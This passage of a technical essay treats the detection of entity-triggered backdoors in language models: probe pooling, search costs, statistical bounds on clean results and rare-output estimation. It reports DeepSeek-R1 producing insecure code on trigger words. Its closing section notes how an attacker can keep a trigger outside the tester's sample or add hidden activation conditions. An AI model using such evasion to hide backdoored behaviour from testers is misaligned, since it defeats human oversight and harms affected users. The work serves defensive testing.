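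The main difficulty with pooling many names in one prompt is that a list of 512 companies doesn't discuss any of them. Aldridge and colleagues mention a similar problem in medical testing, where too much healthy blood dilutes an infected sample below what the test can detect. If the backdoor's firing rate falls in proportion to the number of names, pooling saves no probes, because a pool of eight names needs eight times as many as a single name.

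Smaller pools may work. If a request to compare eight companies lowers the firing rate from 70% to 40%, six probes per pool give a 95% chance of detection. 30,000 responses then cover 40,000 companies instead of 10,000, not counting the extra responses needed to find the right company within a positive pool. If the firing rate falls below about 12%, asking about each company separately works better.

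Arpino, Grometto and Bandeira (2021), in *Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime*, analyse pools in which each positive item fails to register with probability $q$. They use larger pools when $q is higher, which reduces the number of tests needed from a multiple of $1/(1-q)^2$ in earlier results to a multiple of $1/(1-q)$. Larger pools would probably backfire with prompts, because the method assumes that $q$ stays the same as pools grow. Bui, Kojima and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Decoding Schemes for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, let the error depend on the number of items in the pool, which is closer to what a tester would face.

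A little evidence suggests that several triggers can work in the same prompt. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a web app with a prompt that contained several known triggers, including Uyghurs. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% stored passwords with insecure hashing or no hashing. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws. But a search needs one trigger to work among many harmless names, which is harder, and CrowdStrike didn't test that.

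### What published searches cost

The searches below looked for different things, so the totals are a guide to scale and don't rank the methods.

| Search | Candidates | Responses per candidate | Total per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger, fixed tests | One hypothesis at each level of knowledge | 150 | 150 per level |
| Rager and colleagues, topic crawler | Terms that the model lists | Up to 12 | Budget of 1,000 prompts |
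| Buyl and colleagues, political figures | 3,991 people | 6 | About 24,000 descriptions |
| CrowdStrike, insecure code | 121 configurations | 250 | 30,250 |
| Elbouanani and colleagues, politicians | 1,319 names | 450 per language | 593,550 per language |
| Hughes and colleagues, token look-up | About 24,000 tokens | About 150 | 3.6 million |
| Khilar, weight comparison | 49,152 tokens | None | None |

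The crawler's 1,000 prompts may not include its refusal checks. If they did, they would be enough for only eight or nine rounds of ten terms.

ToxScreen's look-up used far more responses per candidate than it needed to find a strong trigger. Three prompts for each of the 24,000 tokens would take 72,000 responses, a fiftieth of the 3.6 million used, and would be enough for a first screening in a model where random tokens rarely produce the payload. The same 3.6 million responses would be enough to test 900,000 entities with four probes each. Four suitable probes would detect even the weakest of the ToxScreen backdoors on Musk 96% of the time.

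A tester who has the necessary weights could start screening with Khilar's method, since recovering one piece of a trigger phrase lets them try the obvious completions in minutes.

### What does a clean result prove?

If $n$ independent responses contain no payload, the tester can be 95% confident that the true payload rate is below about $3/n$. This bound, called the rule of three, follows from setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

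After 30,000 clean responses, the bound on the average firing rate across all the probes is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the tester probed 15,000 entities twice each, and one of them has a backdoor that fires 70% of the time. The average rate over the whole sweep is about 1 in 21,000, which is within the bound. For a single entity with two clean responses, the same calculation rules out only firing rates above 78%.

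The detection formula gives a more useful answer. Suppose the tester starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has a backdoor with $p = 0.7$. If the sweep had a 64% chance of finding it, a clean result lowers the suspicion to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.36}{0.10 \times 0.36 + 0.90} \approx 4\%$$

If the attacker was equally likely to pick any of a million entities, the sweep had a 1.4% chance of finding the trigger, and a clean result leaves the estimated probability of a backdoor at 9.9%. Two testers who disagree about which entities the attacker was likely to pick can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same clean result.

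#### Good–Turing and unseen failures

The rule of three applies to a single payload that the tester can recognise. A tester who finds various kinds of failure can use the Good–Turing estimate for the chance that the next response shows a new kind. The estimate is the share of responses whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 5,000 responses include 15 failures whose kinds each appeared only once, the chance is about $15/5{,}000 = 0.3\%$. When many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably more that haven't appeared yet.

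*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound for this estimate. With $N$ samples and confidence $1-\gamma$, the estimate is within

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

of the true probability. For 30,000 samples and 95% confidence, that is 2.9 percentage points, which is much too coarse for rare triggers.

Testing a subject once may not be enough to rule it out as a trigger. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to cases that have appeared fewer than a chosen number of times. A tester who needs three probes per entity could use it to estimate what share of users' traffic concerns entities probed fewer than three times.

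Testers also tend to check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good. This invalidates ordinary bounds, because each look is another chance to be wrong. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, solve this with an imaginary bet. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that new kinds of failure still have a probability of at least $u$. After each response, the money gets multiplied by

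$$1 + \lambda\,(u - \text{new failure})$$

where "new failure" is 1 if the response shows an unseen kind and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, the tester can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. A tester who does reach 20 can therefore reject the claim, however often they looked. With $\lambda = 1$ and $u = 1\%$, this takes 302 responses in a row without a new failure, almost the same as the rule of three. The full method spreads the money over many bet sizes and starting times, so it needs more.

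On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than both a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated looks and one valid for only a single look. The method requires test inputs drawn from the same distribution as real use, or from one that differs from it in a known way.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) covers methods for estimating the rate of outputs that never appear in the sample. If an output is much rarer than 1 in $n$, then $n$ random inputs will almost always show none, whether its probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. Wu and Hilton tested the methods on small models with one to four layers, using single-token outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they established the true probabilities with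 4.3 billion runs.

They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling draws inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the distortion. An input drawn 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth.
- Activation extrapolation avoids having to find such an input. One version splits each activation into two parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

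Importance sampling did better overall, and both beat random sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses weaknesses in both methods. Searching for inputs often finds none that produce the rarest outputs, which gives an estimate of zero. Recombining activations tends to give estimates that are too high, because it treats the two parts as independent when they aren't. The paper's own method works in stages. It keeps the activations closest to producing the output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six stages, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. This method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and about equal on the third. Recombination can still be the better choice when underestimates are much worse than overestimates,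 because it tends to overestimate.

Work on larger models asks how bad the worst query in a big deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and find that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for requests about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes the figure was 72%, and the forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

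This method probably wouldn't anticipate an entity trigger, because it works when the worst queries are more extreme versions of bad ones already in the test. A model with a narrow backdoor behaves like a clean model on queries about every other entity, and the rate jumps to 70% when a query names the trigger entity. The ten highest scores from a test without that name give no sign of the jump. Leakage to related subjects could reveal the backdoor, but careful attackers can train most of it away.

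### When the attacker chooses outside the sample

All these estimates describe the distribution that the tester sampled. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Wu and Hilton specify the input distribution in advance, as do Parulekar and Liu. Wu and Hilton also warn that a change in distribution can make rare inputs much more likely, especially if an adversary chooses the change.

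Suppose a tester samples 30,000 real user prompts and finds no payload. If the trigger is a company that comes up in one prompt per million, there is a 97% chance that the sample never mentioned it. The upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the payload rate is still correct for users as a whole, but it doesn't reflect the risk to the company's customers, who could get a slanted answer most times they ask. If the attacker's subject has no chance of appearing in the tester's prompts, the measured rate will be zero for any number of queries. The correction that Li and colleagues offer for a known difference in distribution can't fix this, because there are no responses on that subject to reweight.

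A secret random draw, as in an inspection game, gives a guarantee for each entity in the pool, whichever one the attacker prefers. If entity $i$ has probability $r_i$ of being drawn, the chance of catching a backdoor on it is

$$r_i \times \left[1 - (1-p)^n\right]$$

The attacker can still choose an entity outside the pool, or lower $p$ by adding an activation condition that the tester's frames don't meet.
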